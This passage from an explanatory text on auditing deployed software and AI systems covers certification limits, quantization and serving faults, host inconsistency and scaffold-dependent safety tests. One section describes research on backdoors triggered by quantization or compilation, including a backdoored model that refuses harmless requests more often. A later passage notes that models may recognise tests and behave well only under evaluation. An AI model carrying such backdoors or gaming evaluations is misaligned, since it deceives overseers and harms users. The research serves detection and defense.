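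Nobody knows the team's real success rate. Du and Mathur cite difficulties described by another researcher, Pfleeger: the result depends on the testers' skill and familiarity with the system, and there is no simple way to choose what to try or agreed point at which to stop. An attacker may also know something that the testers don't. Fault injection offers a fixed list of changes and a measure of progress, but the list comes from earlier attacks, so a tester can complete it and still miss a new kind of attack.

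### Certificates for one configuration

Common Criteria is an international system for certifying the security of products. The manufacturer describes the product and its security requirements in a document called a security target, and an independent laboratory checks whether the product meets them. This can take years and cost hundreds of thousands of dollars.

The resulting certificate covers only the versions and configurations in the security target, according to CC Users Forum's *What happens when a certified product changes?*, so it does not automatically extend from version 1.0 to 1.0.1. Under the system's rules on updates (Common Criteria, 2004), even the same version on a different hardware or software platform counts as a changed product, so identical software may need a new certification decision when its platform changes. The manufacturer can ask to extend the certificate through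 a process called assurance continuity.

Some certificates exclude features that customers want. sec-certs' *Comparing certificates* includes a record of a Cisco firewall that the laboratory evaluated with certain services disabled. Clustering, which joins several firewalls into one, was untested and out of scope. A customer who turns it on is no longer using the certified configuration, even though the product is certified.

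An evaluation's assumptions about people can matter even more. *sec-certs* (Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues, 2023) cites an analysis of a certified version of Windows whose evaluation assumed a "non-hostile and well-managed user community". That assumption might hold in a small office, but it is plainly false on the internet. A buyer who saw only the certificate's assurance level would not have known about it. The draft standard ISO/IEC 15408-1 tells buyers to check whether the evaluated properties and methods suit their own situation.

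Janovsky and colleagues matched certified products with a public database of vulnerabilities. They found at least one vulnerability for 88 of 1,631 active certificates, probably an undercount because smart card makers seldom report to that database. About 59% of the vulnerabilities became public after certification and 41% before it. Some of the 41% may not have affected the certified configuration, because the matching relied on product names and versions. Products with higher assurance levels tended to have less severe vulnerabilities, but hardly fewer.

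The researchers also read 25 certificate updates issued after a vulnerability had appeared. One update dealt with a vulnerable feature by revising the manual to make sure customers left it disabled. In several others, the argument was that the vulnerability was outside the scope of the certificate, with the reasons in a confidential report. This may be correct, since a certificate cannot cover everything. But customers cannot judge the argument without the reasons, and they may be using the feature that the manufacturer considers out of scope.

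### Writing an audit claim

An auditor can avoid much of this confusion by putting the limits in the verdict itself. Suppose the company repairs its file server. Its policy is now that only employees may use the viewer and that nobody may read the payroll through it. The auditor might write:

| Part of the claim | Entry for the file viewer |
|---|---|
| Artifact | Package version 2.1, identified by its hash |
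| Settings | Own account with few privileges, every interface, login switched on |
| Environment | The named server and operating system version, behind a firewall that admits only the office network |
| Date | December 1, 2026 |
| Assumptions checked | The account cannot open the payroll (tried it); outsiders cannot reach the port (scanned from outside); no link leads out of the shared folder (searched the disk) |
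| Assumptions unchecked | The package matches the reviewed source; only employees have passwords; the processor does not leak data through timing |

Common Criteria's 2023 profile for application software also lists assumptions in a separate section from threats and policies. By dividing them into checked and unchecked, the company can see what it is still taking on trust. An independent rebuild of the package, for instance, could move the first unchecked assumption into the checked group.

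The form also shows how an audit and a code review fit together. A review can support the statement that program P never violates policy S in any environment that satisfies the assumptions A. Divide A into C, the assumptions that the auditor checked, and U, the rest. The audit shows that environment E satisfied C on a certain date. Together they support this claim:

*If the review was right and U was true, P running in E could not violate S on that date.*

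When something changes, the company can see which checks to repeat. If it installs version 2.2 of the viewer, it needs a new hash, and it must check the settings again and probably review the new code. The search for links remains valid if nobody has changed the folder. If someone edits the firewall's rules, the company needs a new scan even though the viewer is the same.

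## How conversion and serving change an AI model

An auditor of an AI system also has to find out what is actually running. Researchers often test a model's weights, the learned numbers that make it up, as the developer published them. Before the model goes into use, the people deploying it usually store the weights in a smaller format, compile the model for a type of chip, choose settings that control how it picks words, and spread requests over many servers. Each step can change the model's answers, even without retraining.

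### From weights to answers

Quantization means storing the weights with fewer bits. A model with 70 billion weights takes up 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and 35 gigabytes at 4 bits, so quantization often determines whether a machine can run the model. In *Mind the Gap*, Egashira, Staab and colleagues (2025) counted more than 70,000 shared models and 100 million downloads for one popular family of quantized formats in the GGUF file standard. Volunteers, rather than the model's developer, often make these files.

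A simple method rounds each weight to the nearest multiple of a step size. Dardini, Stanzione and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models*, write it as:

*stored weight = s × round(w / s)*

Here w is the original weight and s is the step size. If s is 0.1, every weight between 0.25 and 0.35 becomes 0.3.

Suppose two tiny models, A and B, look for three warning signs in a message. Each sign has a weight, and the model blocks the message if the weights of the signs it finds add up to more than 1. A message arrives with all three signs.

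| Model | Weights | Total | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, original | 0.34, 0.34, 0.34 | 1.02 | Block |
| B, original | 0.26, 0.26, 0.26 | 0.78 | Allow |
| A or B, quantized | 0.30, 0.30, 0.30 | 0.90 | Allow |

A test of the original A would correctly show that it blocks this message, but the quantized A lets it through. Nobody could tell from the quantized file whether it came from A or B. Real formats are more complicated, for instance using different step sizes for different groups of weights, but they too store many different weights as the same number. Dardini and colleagues prove that two models with the same quantized version can behave differently, so a test result for an original model does not automatically apply to its converted version.

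Compilers for AI models rearrange the arithmetic to make it faster. A computer rounds each result, so the order of additions can change the total. If it kept only three digits, 100 + 0.4 would give 100, and adding another 0.4 would give 100 again. Adding the two small numbers first would give 100 + 0.8, which rounds to 101.

Chen, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model*, measured this effect with three compilers and three image classifiers on two types of hardware. The compiled models' scores always differed from the originals', but by less than a millionth, and the final answers matched for all 100 images tried in each case. This evidence is reassuring but limited, because nobody can test every possible image, and if a compiler changed 3% of a model's answers, a sample of 100 would still show no change about 5% of the time.

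A language model calculates a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of a word), and separate software picks one. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At zero, the software should always pick the most probable token, yet the same question often gets different answers. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which one question, asked 1,000 times at temperature zero, produced 80 different answers. This can happen because servers process several people's requests together, and the number of requests can affect the order in which the server adds numbers, which changes how the results are rounded.

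A large service has many servers, sometimes with different chips, and its routing software decides which one handles each request. Two people who ask the same question at the same moment may therefore use differently configured copies of the model. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) argues that customers are really using a service, which depends on the provider and the date as well as the model's weights.

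### Three faults at Anthropic

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults in the company's serving systems that made its Claude models give worse answers in August and September 2025.

| Fault | What happened | Known extent |
|---|---|---|
| Routing error | Some requests for the model Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for much longer inputs | 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests from August 5, rising to 16% in the worst hour on August 31 |
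| Corrupted output | A wrong setting on servers with Google's TPU chips occasionally gave a high probability to unsuitable tokens, such as Thai characters in an English answer | Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 on August 25–28, Sonnet 4 from August 25 to September 2; no share published |
| Compiler bug | The software that picks tokens sometimes left out the most probable one | Haiku 3.5, and possibly some requests for Sonnet 4 and Opus 3; no share published |

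A routine change on August 29 to how Anthropic spread requests over its servers made the routing error more frequent. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during the affected period had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server. Some had many, because follow-up messages tended to go to the same server. Customers who used Sonnet 4 through Amazon's cloud were much less affected, with at most 0.18% of requests misrouted.

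The compiler bug arose because Claude's software calculated probabilities in 16 bits, but a default setting let the compiler switch some operations to 32 bits for speed. Different parts of the program could then identify different tokens as most probable, and the program sometimes dropped the most probable token. Anthropic's engineers found the symptom in December 2024 and added a workaround. In August 2025 they rewrote the code and removed the workaround, believing they had fixed the cause.

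The workaround had also masked a separate bug in a fast approximate method for finding the most probable tokens. The method sometimes returned completely wrong results, depending on the batch size, which operations ran before it, and whether the engineers had turned on their debugging tools.

None of these faults was in Claude's weights, so testing the weights on a correctly configured machine would not have revealed them. Anthropic ran benchmarks and safety evaluations, and it normally releases changes to a small group first. The evaluations missed the problem partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. For example, it can produce a stray Thai word and still reach the right answer.

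The small share of affected requests also made the routing error hard to detect. At a rate of 0.8%, only about four of 500 test questions sent through the public service would have reached the wrong servers. Anthropic was not continuously testing the servers that customers used, and its privacy rules limited engineers' access to the affected conversations. The symptoms also differed between platforms, so complaints seemed unrelated. The company began investigating in late August because users kept complaining.

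Anthropic has since replaced the approximate method with an exact but slightly slower one, and promised to run quality tests continuously on its live servers. It also denied ever lowering quality because of high demand. Outsiders can't check that denial or the percentages, which come from the company's own records, but they can compare the answers they get from different services.

### One model, many hosts

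Once a developer publishes a model's weights, other companies can offer the model as a service. In the summer of 2024, Gao, Liang and Guestrin tested 31 such services from nine companies, all offering versions of Meta's model Llama (*Model Equality Testing*, 2024). They sent each service 20 or 25 prompts, about ten times each, gave the same prompts to a copy of Meta's weights, and compared the answers character by character. If answers from the same source resemble one another more than they resemble answers from the other source, the two are probably not running the same model in the same way.

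Eleven of the 31 services failed. Only two of the nine companies had disclosed changes that could affect the answers. One service's answers differed from those of the published Llama weights about as much as the answers of GPT-3.5 Turbo, another company's model, did.

A failed test does not necessarily mean worse answers. On programming problems, services whose text differed more from one another also tended to differ more in accuracy, but the relationship was only moderate. Liang had co-founded Together AI, one of the companies tested, and its services passed every test. The paper discloses this connection and states that Together AI did not see the results before publication.

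*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) found this kind of test much less reliable. The test seldom detected quantization in smaller models, and differences in serving software could produce a false result. The count of eleven may therefore leave out some quantized models and include some services that were running Meta's exact weights.

Later comparisons measured accuracy directly. In August 2025 the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis tested OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b on a mathematics competition, 32 times on each host. *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers* (Willison, 2025) reports that the median score was 93.3% on six of the hosts, 80.0% on Microsoft's Azure and 36.7% on the lowest-scoring host.

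*Token Arena* (Gao, Wang and Yu, 2026) compared 19 services running the same model. Six used an 8-bit format or carried a label such as "Turbo". On average, these six scored 9 points lower in the same competition than the 13 services that used 16 bits, and 5.5 points lower on another mathematics test. Simpler tests of general knowledge showed no gap, so a quick check with easy questions could have missed the loss.

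These figures need some caution because the researchers have ties to an AI company and give the largest gap between hosts in the competition as 12.5 points in one place and 9.5 in another. Their best host also scored only 51.0%, while most hosts in the earlier comparison reached 93.3%. The two groups may have used different settings for how long the model reasons before it answers. If so, that setting affected the scores much more than the number of bits did.

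Karvonen and colleagues used a more precise method to check five hosts of a small Llama model. They collected each host's answers to 2,000 prompts at temperature zero, then used a trusted copy of the model to calculate how strongly that copy would have preferred different tokens. Two hosts closely matched their advertised formats, one near 16 bits and the other at 8 bits. The other three differed more from the trusted copy. Two of those used an older conversation template, which probably explains much of the difference, so their weights may have been accurate.

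A service can also change after someone has tested it. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) looked for prompts on which a model is almost equally likely to begin its answer with either of two tokens. Even a tiny change to the model tends to shift it towards one of them. They sent such prompts to 53 inexpensive services every day for 23 days, and eight services showed a lasting change. Together AI's public change log confirmed one of these changes, in which the company had redirected requests for a model with 7 billion weights to a newer one with 14 billion.

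Choosing a model name with a fixed version number gives customers only limited protection. According to *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), providers may still change the model, the software or the hardware behind that name. The name can be reassigned, like the version labels that attackers moved in the tj-actions case, whereas a hash would identify particular weights.

Some sellers may provide a different model from the one they advertise. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) audited unofficial resellers and found signs of substitution. The study checked its methods by imitating the patterns it had found, such as answering requests for GPT-5 with GLM-4-9B, a small open model.

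These differences also affect research, because evaluators often test models through such services. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* calls bugs and instability at the provider the biggest source of evaluation errors. *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* describes a tool that Moonshot AI now publishes for checking whether a host runs its open model Kimi correctly. In August 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) started an index that compares hosts with its own installation of the official weights.

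### Models that misbehave only after conversion

A malicious developer can publish a model that behaves well in tests but badly after an ordinary user quantizes it. AI researchers call hidden behavior that appears only under a chosen condition a backdoor, and here the condition is quantization. The user's quantization software can be genuine and work exactly as documented.

Egashira and colleagues showed, using three models and nine GGUF formats, that a model can seem harmless at full precision but misbehave after quantization. Once quantized, one version wrote insecure code 88.7 percentage points more often, another inserted content of the attacker's choice into its answers 85.0 points more often, and a third refused harmless requests 30.1 points more often.

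Dardini and colleagues tested two translation models on 1,000 invented military messages. When translating from English into Ukrainian, the altered models never confused friend and enemy at full precision, but did so in up to 85.02% of cases after quantization. Invented messages are probably more repetitive than real ones, which may have made the attack easier. The effect varied between quantization methods, and the number of bits alone did not predict it, so test results for one 4-bit version may not apply to another.

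The consequences can be more direct when a model acts as an agent, because software may carry out its commands before anyone reads them. In *AGENTQ*, Liu and Yan (2026) prepared six models that passed every check at full precision. After quantization, the attacks succeeded in 76% to 100% of attempts, counting only the format that worked best for each model and task.

In one demonstration, Liu and Yan ran two services from identical files. One loaded the weights at 16 bits and behaved normally, while the other loaded them at 4 bits and misbehaved in every trial. Only this setting differed, much as with the file viewer on the laptop and the server. The files' hashes would have matched, so comparing them would not have revealed the danger.

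The attacker can supply just an adapter, a small add-on file that specializes a model for a task. In *Hijacking a Trusted LLM in Real-World Quantized Deployments*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) left the main model unchanged and tested adapters with five quantization methods. One adapter, which screened content for safety, worked properly with the original model, but after the model was quantized, it approved requests it should have blocked.

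Compilation can have the same effect. Chen and colleagues prepared six models and compiled them with three official, unmodified compilers on two types of hardware. Before compilation, the attacker's chosen signal had no effect and four detection tools found nothing wrong. Afterwards, the signal worked every time, while the answers to ordinary inputs stayed the same. Unlike Thompson's compiler, these compilers contained no malicious code. They preserved what their makers intended them to, as did the optimizer that removed the password erasure.

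Chen and colleagues also examined 100 of the most downloaded models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. In 31 they found "natural triggers", input patterns that made the compiled model give a different answer from the original. Nobody had planted these patterns, so they are not evidence of backdoors. The researchers found them by searching for inputs on which the model was almost undecided between two answers, so the result does not show that ordinary users often meet such inputs.

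In all the attacks, the researchers prepared the harmful models or adapters themselves. The experiments show that such attacks are possible, but not how common they are.

### Which version to test

Most quantization involves no attack, and the evidence for those cases is fairly encouraging. Li, Zhu and colleagues cite a systematic study finding that 4-bit quantization largely preserves trustworthiness, although good scores on ordinary tasks can hide remaining risks. Liu and Yan found that honestly quantized versions of two models used tools about as accurately as the originals, and one 4-bit version did slightly better on one test. The damage still depends on the task, as the lower mathematics scores in *Token Arena* show.

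This is a good reason not to repeat every test each time someone converts a model from a trusted developer, but it doesn't justify leaving the converted model untested, because an average over ordinary questions is weak evidence about rare ones. Suppose conversion changes one decision in 10,000. A test with 1,000 questions has a 90% chance of missing this, yet a service that handles a million requests a day would make about 100 changed decisions daily. If an attacker has chosen which decisions change, even a very large sample of ordinary questions may not trigger any of them.

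The final test should therefore use the same converted weights and any adapters that will serve users, compiled for the same type of chip and run with the same sampling settings. It should also access the model the way users do. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) found that scores obtained through a provider's API may not hold for its chatbot.

Testing the original model is still useful, since a fault found there is likely to affect many converted versions. Li, Zhu and colleagues propose asking an adapter the same questions before and after quantization, looking for new mistakes, and repeating the comparison whenever the configuration changes. This helps testers identify mistakes caused by the conversion, but they may still miss a backdoor because they may never try the inputs the attacker chose.

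A company with three types of chip and frequent software updates can't run every test on every combination. It could run the full set on one configuration and smaller comparisons on the others, focused on tasks such as mathematics and programming, where quantization damage has been easiest to detect. Continuous tests through the public service might then catch routing errors like Anthropic's.

A developer who publishes weights has less control, because other people will convert them in ways nobody has tested. The developer can test and release official quantized files, and state the precision, software and settings behind each published result. Anyone who makes a different conversion should test it before relying on those results.

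## Judging a model and judging a deployed AI system

A company that has tested the exact converted weights it will use still hasn't tested its whole product. The product also includes a scaffold, the software that gives the model instructions, memory and tools and decides when to call it. Safety also depends on who uses the product and for what. Researchers disagree about how much can be concluded about safety from the model alone.

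### Is safety a property of the model?

In March 2024 the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor gave their answer in the title of an essay, *AI safety is not a model property*. Their argument is mainly about misuse, and it has four steps:

1. Whether a request is harmful often depends on what the person will do with the answer.
2. The person can keep that context from the model.
3. The model therefore lacks information that it needs to make the right decision.
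4. So defenses against misuse have to be mainly outside the model.

Phishing emails trick people into opening a harmful link or attachment. The email may be an ordinary message about an urgent deadline, with only the attachment malicious. Of 10,000 people who ask a model for such a message, ten might be criminals. If the requests look alike, the model can either write every email and help the criminals, or refuse every request and turn away 9,990 honest people. No amount of training removes this choice. An email scanner can do better because it can examine the attachment.

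Narayanan and Kapoor see the same problem in biology, where most questions a terrorist would need to ask are about ordinary laboratory work. In disinformation, people can mislead others with true statements that a model has summarized accurately.

They allow some exceptions to the first step. Sexual images of children are harmful however they are used, so a model should refuse to make them. They also listed sexual images made without consent until a reader pointed out that a model can't determine whether the person shown has consented. They still think it reasonable for a developer to block all nudity, since that harms society much less than blocking all emails would.

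The second step of the argument has become weaker since 2024 because many models now work as agents. An agent that both writes the email and builds the fake login page has access to the malicious part. But a criminal can still give the two jobs to separate agents, so a narrower form of the argument still holds.

Cullen O'Keefe soon replied with *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (2024), accepting several of the essay's points but objecting to its blanket claim. O'Keefe argues that it sometimes makes sense to intervene on the model and sometimes on the system or its surroundings, and that choosing between them takes skill.

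Much of this disagreement comes from two meanings of "property". Narayanan and Kapoor ask whether people can answer a safety question by looking only at the model, while O'Keefe asks where people should make repairs. Both can be right, as the file viewer example shows. Nobody can tell from its source code whether an installation is secure, but adding a login to the source is still a good idea. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that it is useful to train models to refuse some requests and to probe them for weaknesses, and O'Keefe agrees that some protections belong outside the model. They still differ on the balance, because Narayanan and Kapoor put most defenses against misuse outside the model and O'Keefe does not rank the options in general.

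Anthropic's model Fable 5 is a more recent example of protection placed around a model. Without its safeguards, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*, it would have the same hacking capabilities as Mythos, which Anthropic decided not to release to the general public. Filters block harmful requests to Fable 5, so the decision to release it was a judgment about the model and its filters together. The filters sometimes flag harmless requests too. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument predicts such errors, since a filter that reads only the conversation has no more information about the user's purpose than the model does.

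### Two assistants with the same weights

Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, express the general point as a formula:

*B = f(M, S, C)*

B is the behavior of the deployed system, M is the weights, S is the scaffold, and C is the deployment context, which includes the users, their tasks and any human supervision. (S and C stood for other things in the earlier formulas about programs.)

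Their example compares two imaginary clinical assistants with identical weights. Assistant A passes each question straight to the model and returns the first answer. Assistant B has a scaffold that makes the model ask about the patient's history, current medicines and allergies before it recommends anything. When someone asks about a drug interaction, A answers the question as it stands, while B first asks for any of these details that are missing.

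If the two scaffolds are S₁ and S₂, then f(M, S₁, C) differs from f(M, S₂, C), even though M is the same. A test that depends only on M must give A and B the same score, just as a review of source code alone must give the same result for two installations of identical code. The score therefore can't be accurate for both A and B.

Which assistant is better depends on C. Suppose the question is whether someone taking lisinopril, a blood pressure drug, can safely add a potassium supplement. Lisinopril makes the body retain potassium, and too much potassium is dangerous. A member of the public may not know that kidney disease increases the risk, so B's questions could prevent serious harm. A hospital pharmacist who has the patient's test results has already considered this and may find the questions a waste of time.

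The formula shows that M alone does not determine B, but it doesn't show how much B varies. If scaffolds and contexts made little difference, a test of the model would still be a good guide to the product. Some claims about a model hold for every scaffold. For example, a model that can only translate weather reports won't help anyone design a virus, whatever scaffold it runs in. For a general-purpose model, people have to find out by experiment how far a result carries over to other scaffolds and contexts.

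### What benchmarks measure

Vishwarupe and colleagues first looked at what existing benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) cover. Two outside raters read the documentation of 16 benchmarks and scored each from 0 to 2 on eight features of real use, such as whether it tests how a model handles vague requests. The raters agreed on 120 of the 128 scores.

None of the 16 benchmarks received credit for measuring whether an answer helps the user check it, for example by stating its assumptions. Only τ-bench received even partial credit for measuring users' control over how the model reaches an answer. Four benchmarks focused on longer interactions, but they measured different things, so none covered those interactions fully.

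The result of zero out of 16 depended on one close decision. A coder had given the benchmark HELM partial credit for including measures of explanation, but the final rating was zero, on the grounds that those measures serve researchers and not users. The eight features come from research on how people work with computers, and Vishwarupe and colleagues concede that a different list would have produced a different audit. An audit of documents can show that benchmarks leave something out, but not that the omission matters.

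For that they ran a small experiment, giving three models 15 medical, legal and technical questions under four sets of instructions, for a total of 180 transcripts. Twelve of the questions lacked important details. Two coders rated the answers without being told which instructions the model had received. The table shows the average rating, from 0 to 2, for how well the answers to those twelve questions helped the user check the answers.

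| Model | Plain chatbot | Told to ask for missing details | Told to propose a plan first | Told to help the user check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.33 | 2.00 |
| GPT-4o | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 1.25 | 0.42 | 0.75 | 0.50 |

The last set of instructions raised Claude's score from 0.42 to the maximum but had no measurable effect on GPT-4o's. Llama scored best with no special instructions, although the differences between its scores could be due to chance. A scaffold that works well with one model may therefore have no effect on another, so a company that replaces the model in its product can't assume that the old scaffold will still work.

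This evidence is suggestive at most. Each average comes from only 12 transcripts, nobody measured whether the advice was correct, and the scaffolds were only written instructions, with no tools, memory or real users. Claude scored high partly because it followed an instruction to do exactly what the coders were rating. The coders could probably often guess the instructions from the answers, for example when a reply asked the user to approve a plan. After a first round, they met to clarify their definitions and rated the same transcripts again, which probably improved their agreement.

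To illustrate the scaffolds, Vishwarupe and colleagues include a separate conversation in which GPT-4o, told to help the user check, states its confidence and assumptions and suggests a blood test. It is also unclear why GPT-4o so rarely did this in the experiment.

They also propose a rule that a test at one level, such as a test of a bare model's answers, gives only an upper bound for claims about a more complete system. Their own data count against this, since Claude's result rose from 0.42 as a plain chatbot to 2.00 with a scaffold. A scaffold can make a model's behavior better or worse, so a result for the bare model is neither an upper nor a lower bound.

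### Six models in four setups

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026), first published in March and revised in October, reports a much larger experiment. It used six leading models from February 2026 and 2,617 questions from four benchmarks. One benchmark tests for social bias, one for common misconceptions, and one for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with whatever the user believes. The fourth combines two collections of requests to test whether a model refuses the dangerous ones and answers the harmless ones.

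Each model answered the questions in four setups:

- In the direct setup, the model simply received the question.
- In the ReAct setup, the model could reason in steps and use a calculator, a notepad and a search of the question's text.
- In the critic setup, a second copy of the model reviewed the answer for bias, errors and sycophancy, and the first copy could then revise it once.
- In the map-reduce setup, the model split the question into smaller ones, answered each separately, and combined the results. Only the last step received the original question.

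This should have given 2,617 × 6 × 4 = 62,808 answers. Gringras excluded 2,696, which left 60,112. Of the excluded answers, 2,000 were sycophancy answers that were supposed to come from Gemini 3 Pro but came from Gemini 2.5 Pro, another case of a service running a different model from the one requested.

With direct questioning, 75.9% of the answers counted as safe. Gringras had decided in advance to treat results as practically equivalent if they differed by less than 2 percentage points on average. ReAct and the critic each lowered the figure by 0.8 points, which is within that margin. Map-reduce lowered it by 7.3 points, or about one additional unsafe answer for every 14 questions.

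These averages conceal larger changes on individual benchmarks. The table gives the change in percentage points from the direct setup.

| Benchmark | ReAct | Critic | Map-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social bias | −0.2 | −7.6 | −8.3 |
| Common misconceptions | +0.6 | +4.1 | −19.3 |
| Sycophancy | +0.3 | +2.1 | +0.2 |
| Refusals | −5.2 | −0.5 | +6.7 |

The critic made models slightly more accurate on questions about bias that had no definite answer, but much less accurate on those that had one. On questions that stated plainly which of two people did something, accuracy fell from 84.9% to 67.9%. In a related experiment with strict instructions to look for bias, models more often replied that they couldn't tell, even when the passage contained the answer. All versions of that experiment made the same four calls to the model, and the mildest instructions changed accuracy by less than 4 points,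 so the wording mattered more than the number of steps.

The differences between models were larger still. On the sycophancy benchmark, the average score was almost the same for map-reduce as for the direct setup, but some models scored much higher with map-reduce and others much lower. The table shows the share of answers that did not go along with the user's opinion.

| Model | Direct | Map-reduce | Change in points |
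|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49.0% | 32.2% | −16.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 42.5% | 45.8% | +3.3 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.6% | 30.4% | −4.2 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 32.2% | 33.4% | +1.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 11.0% | 29.8% | +18.8 |

A company that compared Claude and Llama directly would have found a gap of 38 points. In a product built on map-reduce, the gap would have been 2.4 points, and Claude would have fallen from first place to third. Gringras found that Claude carried the user's opinions into the smaller questions about twice as often as Llama, and that sycophantic answers were more common when this happened. That may explain part of the difference, but Gringras looked for the pattern only after seeing the results.

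### What went wrong in map-reduce

Three of the four benchmarks are multiple-choice tests. When a model split up a question, it usually left out the answer options, so the intermediate calls had to answer an open question. The final call received the options again, along with the partial answers from the intermediate calls.

On 200 questions about bias and misconceptions, Claude gave 189 safe answers when asked directly and 157 with ordinary map-reduce. When Gringras repeated the questions with the options added to every call, Claude gave 186, recovering 29 of the 32 lost answers. Three other models recovered between 40% and 66% of their losses, and Llama recovered none.

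For Claude at least, most of the loss on these questions looks like an environment fault. The model answered the questions it received and the scaffold divided up the work as intended, but necessary information was lost between the scaffold and the model. Testing the model alone could not have revealed this. An auditor could find it by recording the input to each call. Gringras recommends the same check for safety instructions, which can be lost in the same way.

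A scaffold's name doesn't reliably show whether it has this problem. On 50 questions about bias, DeepSeek's score fell 28 points with Gringras's version of map-reduce, but only 4 with a version built with LangChain, a popular toolkit, that also included the original question in every call.

Part of the 7.3-point drop may also reflect the test more than safety. Gringras compared multiple-choice and open versions of the same questions, and the share of safe answers was 5 to 20 points higher for the open versions. A program marked the multiple-choice answers, while an AI model judged the open ones, so the gap reflects the marking method as well as the question format.

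Marking can cause large errors. In a side test of ready-made toolkits, a program that looked for a single capital letter as the answer mistook the word "I" for an answer. The gap between two toolkits was 48 points, and it fell to 15 after Gringras fixed the program.

### Do scaffolds matter more than models?

Gringras also calculated how much of the variance in whether answers were safe each choice explained. The type of scaffold explained 0.5% and the choice of benchmark 15.1%, about 33 times as much. This is good evidence that scaffolds do not dominate everything else. Two of the three scaffolds made little difference on average, and changing the form of a question could change a score by more than any scaffold changed the overall average.

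But a share of variance is little help in judging a particular product. Suppose two models each give 50% safe answers without a scaffold, and adding one takes the first to 68% and the second to 32%. The average is still 50%, so the scaffold on its own explains none of the variance, even though it changed each model's score by 18 points. The sycophancy results closely resemble this example. In the most extreme case, DeepSeek's score on common misconceptions differed by 47.5 points between its best and worst setups.

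The 15.1% is also less surprising than it sounds, because some benchmarks are harder than others. Models passed 90.8% of the bias questions directly but only 33.8% of the sycophancy questions. By the same calculation, the choice of model explained just 1.5% of the variance, which does not mean that it hardly matters which model a company uses.

The figures therefore support testing each combination of model and scaffold for the behavior that matters in the product. They don't support a general claim that scaffolds make models less safe, or that one type is always harmless. They also give little support to a single overall safety score. Gringras estimated how reliably such a score would rank models if the scaffolds and benchmarks changed. The estimate was 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, but with so few models the true value could be anywhere from 0 to 0.88.

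The study's scaffolds were also simpler than most real products and could not search the web. The benchmarks cover fairly mild problems, so the results may not carry over to hacking or deliberate deception. Gringras built the testing software mainly with Claude Opus 4.6, one of the models under test. Without Claude's results, the drop for map-reduce is 5.6 points instead of 7.3, and the small effects of the other two scaffolds are no longer statistically significant.

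### Are weights like source code?

Many products can contain the same weights, just as they can contain the same source code, so a flaw in the weights can affect all of them and a correction can improve all of them. A judgment about weights, like one about code, also needs stated conditions. Vishwarupe and colleagues suggest replacing "model M is aligned" with a statement of how M scored on particular measures, with a particular scaffold and in a particular context. Researchers could write "not measured" where that is true. The audit claim for the file server is similar, with its separate list of unchecked assumptions.

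The comparison does not extend to reviewing the weights. A programmer can read the file viewer's source and work out that it has no login, but nobody can read a model's billions of weights and work out what it will do in every situation. People mostly learn about a model by running it, which requires some instructions, some settings and a way of asking questions. Gringras points out that asking a bare model questions in a fixed format is itself a context. A typical "model test" is therefore more like trying out the viewer on the programmer's own laptop than like reviewing its code. It measures f(M, S₀, C₀), where S₀ and C₀ are the simplest scaffold and context available.

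Weights also lack a specification in the usual sense. Developers publish rules for how their models should behave, but training only pushes a model toward those rules rather than implementing them line by line. So people can seldom check weights against a specification, as they would check code before calling a software fault emergent. If a chatbot gives dangerous advice with one scaffold and not another, people may never agree on whether the model or the scaffold is at fault, even if they know exactly how to prevent the advice.

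The option that restricts a file server to localhost has the same documented effect on every machine. But much of a scaffold is written in ordinary language, and the same sentence can change one model's behavior without affecting another's, as the experiment with Claude and GPT-4o suggests. An administrator has to test such an instruction because its effect can't be looked up in a manual.

Perhaps the most important difference is that a model can respond to signs of where it is running. Unlike the file viewer, a model can adjust its answers if its instructions state that it works for a museum, which is useful if the instructions are true. But it may also recognize a test. Gringras cites a finding in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that leading models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. Such a model might behave well only during evaluation, so even a test of the right weights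 in the right scaffold could give misleading results.

Ordinary programs can also check their surroundings, as the xz backdoor did, but somebody had to write that check, and an investigator who found the hidden instructions could read it. A model can develop a tendency to respond to its surroundings during training without anyone intending it, and no line of code would reveal it. Evaluators can make their tests look more like real use and keep monitoring the system after release. They also have to set up the test environment correctly, which several AI companies failed to do in 2026.

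### Who has to test what

A company that deploys one product has to test only its own combination of model, scaffold and use. The model's developer can't test every product that others will build, but knows more about the weights and can change them. It makes sense to divide the work this way, and the EU's AI Act does so to some extent.

The Act treats a model as a component that becomes an AI system only when other parts, such as a user interface, are added. Developers of general-purpose models must document them and inform companies that build on them of the models' capabilities and limits. If a model poses a "systemic risk", its developer must also evaluate it (including with simulated attacks), reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The Act presumes such a risk when training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Narayanan and Kapoor criticize such thresholds for depending on the model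 alone.

Other duties apply to whole systems with high-risk uses, such as selecting job applicants. The company that provides the system must manage its risks, make human oversight possible and ensure suitable accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The organization that uses it must follow the provider's instructions and monitor how it works in practice.

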